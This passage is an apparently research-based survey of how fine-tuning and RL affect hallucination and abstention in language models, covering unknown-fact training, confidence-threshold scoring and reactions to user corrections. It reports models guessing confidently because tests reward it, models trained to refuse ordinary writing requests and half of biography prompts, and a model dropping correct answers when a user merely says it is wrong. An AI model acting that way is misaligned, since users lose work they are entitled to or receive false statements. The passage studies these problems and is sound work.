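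A reward model does more harm when it overrates false claims than when it underrates true ones. If it overrates an invented prize in a biography, for example, RL makes such inventions more likely, whereas underrating a real prize only teaches the trained model to leave it out.

Kang and colleagues therefore tried to build a reward model that errs toward scores that are too low. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, scored each claim with an automated checker (+2 if true, −3 if false), and trained another copy of Llama 2 7B to predict the scores. Because both copies had the same gaps in knowledge, the training answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which included facts that Llama 2 hadn't learned. This model greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects.

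| Share of generated facts that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two RL models produced about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from the second producing fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

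Caution may not explain the whole improvement. The cautious reward model had also trained on answers similar to those it later scored, which could have made it more accurate in general.

### Unknown facts also damage known ones

Training on unfamiliar answers can also make a model fail on questions that it used to answer correctly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023.

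They first had to establish which facts the model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. They called a fact "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong and "highly known" if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

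The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on test questions had fallen. Across the runs, the relationship was close to linear ($R^2 = 0.86$):

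$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Each additional 10% of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned was associated with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points.

The effect was larger than average on facts the model had known well. When every training example was an unknown fact, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. With training on highly known facts only, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on other kinds of question. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are located could increase errors about who founded a company.

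Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". In the version with half known and half unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% through long training. With the original labels, it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. These figures have different denominators, since the model with the original labels answered everything and the other answered 58.7% of questions at first and 55.6% later. As shares of all questions, they become:

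| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original labels, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" labels, best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" labels, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but they also lowered the share of correct answers by 4 to 7 points. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff for medical questions, but not necessarily for trivia.

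### Why new facts do this

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) points to a different cause. The study first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. As the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

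They then compared three explanations: a habit of answering, a shortage of capacity, and interference between similar facts. To test these, they taught models about made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. Learning a million places with realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but with random identifiers the loss was 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

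Names that mixed the two kinds gave intermediate results. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 for names with two random parts, 7.2 for names with one, and 10.3 for fully name-like ones. The more closely the model's internal representations of the new places resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning, the larger the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each place has an internal vector $k$ that leads to its country. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" as the answer for Milan changes by

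$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) \approx \eta\, c\,\big(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is positive and depends only on the answers. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the change is large. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once enough such changes add up for another country's score to overtake Italy's.

The formula accounts for the order of the results, but not for their size. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for name-like places. Taken literally, the formula predicts from these values that a million random identifiers would do more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account.

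This is some of the clearest evidence that a shortage of capacity doesn't cause these errors. With about 200 possible countries, a million such facts take under 8 million bits. At Li's lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter, that is around 0.25% of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold. The amount of information was the same for both kinds of name, but the damage was very different. This result doesn't show what would happen if the new facts filled a much larger share of the model.

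The case against a habit of answering is weaker. Random identifiers look nothing like ordinary names, so a model could learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it answers questions about cities. The experiment also measured only questions the model had answered correctly before, so it does not refute the hypothesis of Kang and colleagues, which concerns questions the model could never answer.

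Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the distribution of unknown facts matters more than their total share. They used invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, major and university). If all the training examples about one attribute were unknown, the model did badly on that attribute, even when there were few such examples. Keeping some known examples of the same attribute limited the damage until unknown ones dominated. Gekhman's linear relationship might not reflect this effect because it came from datasets that mixed many kinds of fact.

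Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Without the name, a model can only give an answer that suits the kind of question. Similarly, Ghosal and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead to generic but plausible answers even when the model has the relevant knowledge, according to *PRISM* (2026). But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable when they fine-tuned on new people, and they reproduced the damage in a small network with no attention. The results might differ because Zucchet's fine-tuning data had the same format as the pretraining data, while Dang's switched to questions and answers. Weaker attention to names is therefore probably one cause of these errors, but not a necessary one.

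As one proposed repair, Dang and colleagues finished the training with known facts. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the training worked less well.

Kaplan and colleagues instead used a KL penalty like the one in Marek's replay experiments, but computed it on the new training data. This cut the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The methods they tried that restrict the weights directly, including elastic weight consolidation, did little better than ordinary SFT.

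### Training only on what the model knows

If unknown facts in the training answers cause these errors, a developer can also remove those facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied this idea to Llama 3 by aligning the fine-tuning examples with the model's pretraining knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach *knowledge-aligned SFT* and compares several versions of it on Qwen 3 4B, using 3,468 prompts and answers written by volunteers.

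Recall Rewrite, the version that reduced errors most, splits each training answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

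Another version, UNIT, removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Becker and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They reported the percentage of supported claims, from which the unsupported ones follow approximately:

| | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
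| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

UNIT removed about a third of the false claims and kept almost all the true ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims, but the model refused to write about half of the people. For the rest, it made about 10 true claims per person, the same as ordinary SFT, and 8 false ones, compared with 18 for ordinary SFT. Part of that improvement must come from skipping the least-known people, since almost all the people it refused to write about were ones the ordinary model had hallucinated about.

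In a third version, FLAME, the base model writes the training answers to factual questions. This did no better than ordinary SFT. On-policy data limits forgetting, but a base model's own answers include hallucinations, which training can reinforce.

These methods differ in several ways at once, so Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only which factual claims they kept. All three models trained on the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals:

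| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came between 50% and 100%, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The answers in the 0% version were also somewhat shorter, and the experiment didn't control for length.

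The refusals are the best recent support for the hypothesis of Kang and colleagues. Each model was trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. In the other two datasets, many ordinary answers also contained claims outside the model's knowledge, so the typical response to an unfamiliar subject was a detailed answer, and this became the models' default. Adding examples of "I don't know" is therefore not enough if other answers in the training data still state facts outside the model's knowledge.

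A model trained with Recall Rewrite also refuses too often. On a test that pairs real questions with versions about invented things, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT, but a larger share of its refusals were for questions that had an answer. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. The method's filter treats knowledge of a form, such as how many lines a haiku has, as a factual claim, so a failed check might have turned some ordinary writing tasks into training examples of refusal.

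## Training a model to say it does not know

A developer can teach a model to abstain by using "I don't know" as the training label for questions the model can't answer. But developers also want high test scores, and most tests give no credit for abstaining.

### How right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0. If a model's best answer is correct with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore never has a lower expected score than abstaining, and has a higher one whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer.

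Suppose two models can answer the same 60 questions correctly on a test of 100. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses on all of them and gets 4 right. The abstaining model scores 60% and the guessing model scores 64%, even though the guessing model made 36 false statements. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the guessing model.

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular tests are graded, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while the main tests reward guessing.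 Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### The confidence threshold

Their proposal is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then earns an average of

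$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% confident gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering. At 70% confidence it loses 0.2 points, and at 75% it breaks even. The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 with rewards of +2, 0 and −3, which follow the same rule with a threshold of 60%.

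The rule would change how gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini compare on SimpleQA, where they answered 26% and 75% of the questions wrongly. Per 100 questions, their scores would be:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini comes out ahead only if the threshold is below about 4%. At a threshold of 0.5, both models score worse than one that abstains on every question. However, neither model was answering under these penalties, so they might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated them.

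Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. Some human exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does better under a high penalty and a bold one does better under a low penalty, so no single model is best unless it is always right. With a stated threshold, one model can adjust its behaviour and be best at every penalty level. Kalai and colleagues call this ability *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check it by changing the threshold and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a probability.

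*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same scoring to products that retrieve documents before they answer. A wrong answer costs 4 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, but the products aren't told about the penalty. The test therefore measures how cautious they are by default, not whether they can follow a threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their rule. It treats all errors as equally bad, although a false medical claim can do more harm than a wrong date in a quiz. It does not account for partial answers such as "sometime in autumn". A biography contains many claims, so grading it as right or wrong loses detail. The right penalty also depends on the user and the task, so any threshold in a general test is somewhat arbitrary.

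I think a more serious limitation is that the rule depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Penalties can remove guesses the model doubts, but not errors it is sure of. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports high confidence on incorrect answers to TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions. If a model is 95% confident in a false date, it should still answer at a threshold of 75%, and a larger penalty won't help until the threshold passes 95%.

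### Training one model to follow any threshold

The same scoring can serve as a reward in RL. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and based the reward on it. It failed because the model hallucinated about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to GRPO, the algorithm that ERT used.

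This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong answers. The rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. Subtracting the average gives ±1 in the first case and ±5 in the second, but dividing by the standard deviation turns both into ±1. A wrong answer therefore has the same effect on the weights at both thresholds.

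The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The size of the penalty matters only if a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer as training continued.

He and colleagues removed the division, but this made the penalty at a threshold of 0.9 81 times as large as at 0.1, so prompts with high thresholds could dominate training. To limit this, they multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it scales every reward for a given prompt by the same positive factor. With $b = 1$, a correct answer gets a reward of $1-t$ and a wrong one gets $-t$.

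They raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, the model barely distinguished them.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. On average over eight tests, raising the threshold, which is the accuracy the user asks for, from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the highest threshold. Learning to abstain only slightly reduced the model's accuracy when it had to answer everything, to 46.6% compared with 47.1% for a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

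The capacity hypothesis, which Mohamadi et al. argued for in 2025, is that one model has too little capacity to learn the best behaviour for every penalty. But He et al. showed that a fairly small model could learn different behaviour for different penalties once they changed the training algorithm, so a lack of capacity was probably not what stopped ERT.

An alternative is to train a model to report its confidence and have a separate program discard answers below the threshold. He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR, a method of this kind. Theirs came closer to the requested accuracy with both the 30-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models. It scored better overall with the larger model but worse with the smaller one, because the overall score also rewards answering more questions correctly.

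### The hallucination tax

Ordinary RL with verifiable rewards grades answers the way most tests do, so it should also discourage models from saying they do not know. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems that have no definite answer.

They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems, mostly from competitions, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make them unanswerable. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add a condition that conflicts with reality, change the question to one about something the problem doesn't mention, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged if none of these edits would give a plausible result.

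In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The altered version leaves out the fact that the list starts with 1. Without it, the list could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on some unanswerable problems identified both the length and the starting point as unknown, and abstained.

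Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's were altered correctly, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's rate was lower mostly because many of its problems were still answerable or obviously broken. The training data therefore contained some errors, but humans had verified the 246 problems in the test set.

The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ the probability that the model solves it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$. If the model is 99% sure that a problem has an answer but has only a 2% chance of finding it, abstaining earns 0.01 and guessing earns about 0.02. Unlike the confidence threshold, then, this reward trains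 a model to abstain when information is missing but can still encourage guessing on problems that are merely too hard.

Shi and colleagues trained four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test before RL and on 8% after ordinary RL. The other three models abstained on at most 1% after ordinary RL. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. For both kinds of training, the table shows abstention on UMWP and SelfAware (a set of unanswerable factual questions) and accuracy on AMC23 (a mathematics competition).

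| | UMWP, abstained | SelfAware, abstained | AMC23, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The unanswerable problems made the three larger models abstain much more often, but accuracy on AMC23 fell by 3 to 10 points. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the exact size of this loss is uncertain even with eight runs. On the 1,320 easier problems of GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points.

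The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely learned to abstain on mathematics, but this seems to depend on the amount of data. When unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set, it abstained on an average of about 90% of problems across the three unanswerable tests, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Larger shares reduced some models' accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. A 1% share had almost no effect on any model.

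Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer, which made abstaining easier. The tests counted only that exact reply, so a model that explained which fact was missing without using the phrase would have failed. The high abstention rates might not carry over to ordinary conversations, where users rarely give this instruction.

Shi and colleagues also interpret the SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. I don't think the test can show this, because all of its questions were unanswerable (such as where all aliens are located) and the study included no answerable factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, so the 99% score doesn't show how well the models could tell what they knew from what they didn't.

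### Reasoning and abstention

Research on other models supports the main finding. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It measured recall, or how often models abstained when they should have. A language model judged the responses and counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so the measure is more generous than one that requires an exact phrase. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

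Tülu 3's developers published a version of the models from each stage of training. SFT and training on human preferences mostly increased abstention, but the final stage, RL with verifiable rewards, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Fine-tuning for reasoning had reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on questions about mathematics and science, the subjects these models train on most.

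Letting the models reason for longer didn't fix this. As the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

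If so, RL may mainly suppress abstaining rather than the ability to recognise an unanswerable problem. This would help explain why the hallucination tax is so easy to reduce. The two instruction-tuned models that Shi and colleagues trained often reached their full abstention rate within 50 steps, which seems quick for learning a new skill.

### How to decide what a model knows

No model can answer a mathematics problem that lacks a necessary fact, so the same labels work for every model, but the label for a factual question depends on what the model being trained knows. Researchers have tried several ways to determine that label.

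The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it each question once. R-Tuning, a common method from 2024, keeps the correct answer as the training label if the model answered correctly and uses "I don't know" as the label if it didn't. One answer is weak evidence because the model may have guessed correctly or missed a fact it usually recalls. A stricter version samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions the model gets right every time or wrong every time.

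*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses agreement between the model's answers instead. During RL, the model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as abstaining. A smaller language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. An answer earns the confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group has fewer than five.

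Suppose six of ten answers give a person's birthday as 15 June and the other four give four different dates. The reward is then higher when the model marks 15 June as "sure" and the other dates as "unsure". The model can therefore express different confidence in each answer, whereas a single uncertainty score for the question would be the same for all ten.

But six answers can agree on the wrong date, so An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure". The full method therefore still needs the right answers, even though the reward for agreement can be computed without them.

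The model's internal state offers another signal. In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), An, Lou and colleagues train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to predict from this state whether the model will answer correctly. One version reads the state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe is unreliable when $w \cdot x + b$ is close to zero. In the tenth of the data closest to zero, it did little better than chance at separating known questions from unknown ones. An and colleagues therefore kept only the quarter of the questions farthest from zero, and fine-tuned the model to answer those the probe classed as known and abstain on the others.

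The probe method brought a modest improvement. On TriviaQA, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 77.6 on a combined measure of answering and abstaining, compared with 75.0 for ordinary R-Tuning and 76.2 for the version with ten samples. So repeated sampling already captures much of what the probe detects, at least on questions like those in the training set.

### Measuring excessive abstention

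A test that counts only hallucinations would give a perfect score to a model that never answers. The combined measure, which An and Xu introduced, prevents this. It starts by asking the original model every question. Those it gets right are "known" and those it gets wrong are "unknown". The trained model's responses then fall into five groups:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
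| Unknown | not counted | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

$N_3$ is the number of questions on which the model abstains although the original model answered correctly. Two scores summarise the table:

$$F_{\text{ans}} = \frac{2N_1}{2N_1 + 2N_2 + N_3 + N_4} \qquad F_{\text{abs}} = \frac{2N_5}{N_3 + N_4 + 2N_5}$$

$F_{\text{ans}}$ measures how well the model still answers known questions, and $F_{\text{abs}}$ how well it abstains on unknown ones. The combined measure is their harmonic mean, $2F_{\text{ans}}F_{\text{abs}}/(F_{\text{ans}}+F_{\text{abs}})$, which is low if either score is low.

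For example, suppose the trained model is tested on 60 known and 40 unknown questions. It answers 45 of the known questions correctly and 3 wrongly, and abstains on the other 12. It answers 10 of the unknown questions wrongly and abstains on the other 30. Then $F_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.76, $F_{\text{abs}}$ is 0.73 and the combined measure is 0.75. If the model abstained on all 100 questions, $F_{\text{abs}}$ would still be 0.57, but $F_{\text{ans}}$ and the combined measure would be zero.

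$F_{\text{abs}}$ can be misleading on its own when most questions are unknown. On SimpleQA, a Llama 3 model trained with R-Tuning had an $F_{\text{abs}}$ of 96 out of 100 but an $F_{\text{ans}}$ of only 15. The measure also counts a lucky guess by the original model as knowledge, because each question is asked only once. And it does not count it as an improvement if training helps the model recall an answer it previously got wrong.

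Training a model to abstain always seems to involve a trade-off between hallucination and excessive abstention. An and colleagues trained models on 20,000 questions and varied the share labeled with real answers rather than "I don't know". As that share increased, the models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. They found no mix that eliminated both problems. The confidence threshold doesn't remove the trade-off, but it lets the user decide which kind of mistake matters more.

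### Whether abstention carries over to new subjects

Users ask about many subjects that the abstention training didn't cover. An and Xu studied this distribution shift by training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about relations between things. They tested it on general trivia (TriviaQA), questions people had typed into Google (NQ) and science exam questions (SciQ). The table shows the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly, so both errors and abstentions lower the figure.

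| | Pararel | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| RL with one uncertainty score per question | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| RL with the reward of An and Xu | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

R-Tuning scored highest on the combined measure for Pararel, at 79.0 compared with 74.3 for An and Xu's method. On TriviaQA, it fell to 49.5, while theirs fell only to 70.8. The R-Tuning model still abstained on the new subjects, but far too often, and it lost well over half of its correct answers. It seems to have learned when to abstain on the training questions rather than a general way to recognise what it knows. Both RL methods did better on the new subjects, which suggests that the training algorithm matters as well as the signal. Even the best method lost about 40% of the model's correct answers on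 NQ.

More varied training questions may help. An and colleagues used R-Tuning to train the same Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, which covers many subjects. The model's combined score was 58.7 on NQ and 63.5 on SciQ, compared with 43.5 and 39.5 after training on Pararel. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings and graded answers differently. Adding the probe raised the scores further, to 64.0 and 68.3.

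An and colleagues also tested whether abstention learned from trivia would help a model answer questions about a document in its prompt. The document always contained the answer. Before training, the model answered 71% correctly and 29% wrongly. With the better of the two probe versions, it answered 56% correctly and 9% wrongly, so it lost about 15 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 20 wrong ones. By the rule of Kalai and colleagues, this is worthwhile only if the user's threshold is above about 44%.

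The threshold training of He and colleagues transferred unevenly. Their model trained on mathematics and HotpotQA, and they measured how far its accuracy fell short of the requested threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Ordinary RL | RL with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 2.7 | 0.0 |
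| HotpotQA | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 25.8 | 9.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge in many fields) | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 38.9 | 38.1 |

The model improved most on the kinds of question in the training data. Difficulty can't fully explain this, because AIME was harder for the model than GPQA, yet it improved much more on AIME. Raising the threshold on AIME removed wrong answers much faster than correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the model can solve many AIME problems, so it has both solvable and unsolvable problems to tell apart, whereas it lacks the facts needed to answer most SimpleQA questions.

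That shouldn't prevent the model from abstaining on nearly all of SimpleQA, though. It answered fewer questions than the model trained with ordinary RL, but its answers were hardly more accurate. A small shortfall can also be uninformative. On GSM8K, the model gets over 90% of problems right without abstaining, so it could guess on every hard problem and still meet all the thresholds.

How often models abstain also depends on the kind of unanswerable question. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained) ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with details missing. A model that has learned to say that nobody knows where aliens live won't necessarily ask for a dog's weight when a user asks how much prednisone to give the dog at 5 mg per kilogram.

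In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, possibly because the training data contained few of them. Model size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. These models all date from 2024, and the newest in the study from early 2025, so the abstention rates don't describe current models.

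It may be harder to train a model to abstain on questions about familiar subjects than on questions about unfamiliar ones. After probe training, An and colleagues' Qwen3 model abstained on about 94% of questions about invented entities, but on only 68% to 71% of questions that rest on a false claim about real things. They suggest that familiar names make the model overconfident. This fits the earlier finding that wrong answers about popular subjects often draw on real associations.

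A developer can also ask a model to abstain without further training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's question, describing the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing unnecessary abstentions. This is an easy first step, but the prompt has to describe the relevant kinds of question in advance, and it can't show the model which facts it has stored.

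## Whether a model can fix an answer when a user says it is wrong

When a user says an answer is wrong, that message becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next answer. The model's weights don't change, so a correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

### Three kinds of feedback

A user can supply the right answer, say where the error is, or say only that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June. What it can do next depends on whether it has stored the real date:

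| User's reply | The model has stored the date | The model hasn't stored the date |
|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | It can try again and may recall the date | 364 dates remain, so it should abstain |
| "The month is wrong" | It can rule out June and may recall the date | 335 dates remain, so it should still abstain |
| The real date | It can check the date against what it has stored | It can repeat the date but can't check it |

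Ruling out a wrong answer helps more when the model has stored some information about the right one. Suppose the model gives 15 June a probability of 60%, the real date 30% and all other dates combined 10%. Ruling out 15 June raises the real date's probability to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If the model instead gives every date of the year the same probability, ruling out 15 June raises the real date's probability only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364.

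A user who supplies the real date can fix the answer whether or not the model has stored that date. But a model that hasn't stored it has to rely on the user, and would have just as much basis for accepting a false date.

### Corrections to short factual answers

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured these effects by asking Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and continuing each conversation in several different ways. The model first got 119 questions right and 81 wrong. The table shows how many answers changed after each kind of reply:

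| User's reply | Wrong answers fixed, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Says the model is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 85% |
| States a false answer | 1 | 77 | 22% |
| Says the model is wrong and gives a false answer | 0 | 30 | 45% |

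(Most of the 15 right answers lost in the fourth row were scoring errors.)

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong did far more harm than good, because it made the model change its answers without helping it find better ones. Giving it the right answer fixed most errors, whether or not it was also told that it was wrong.

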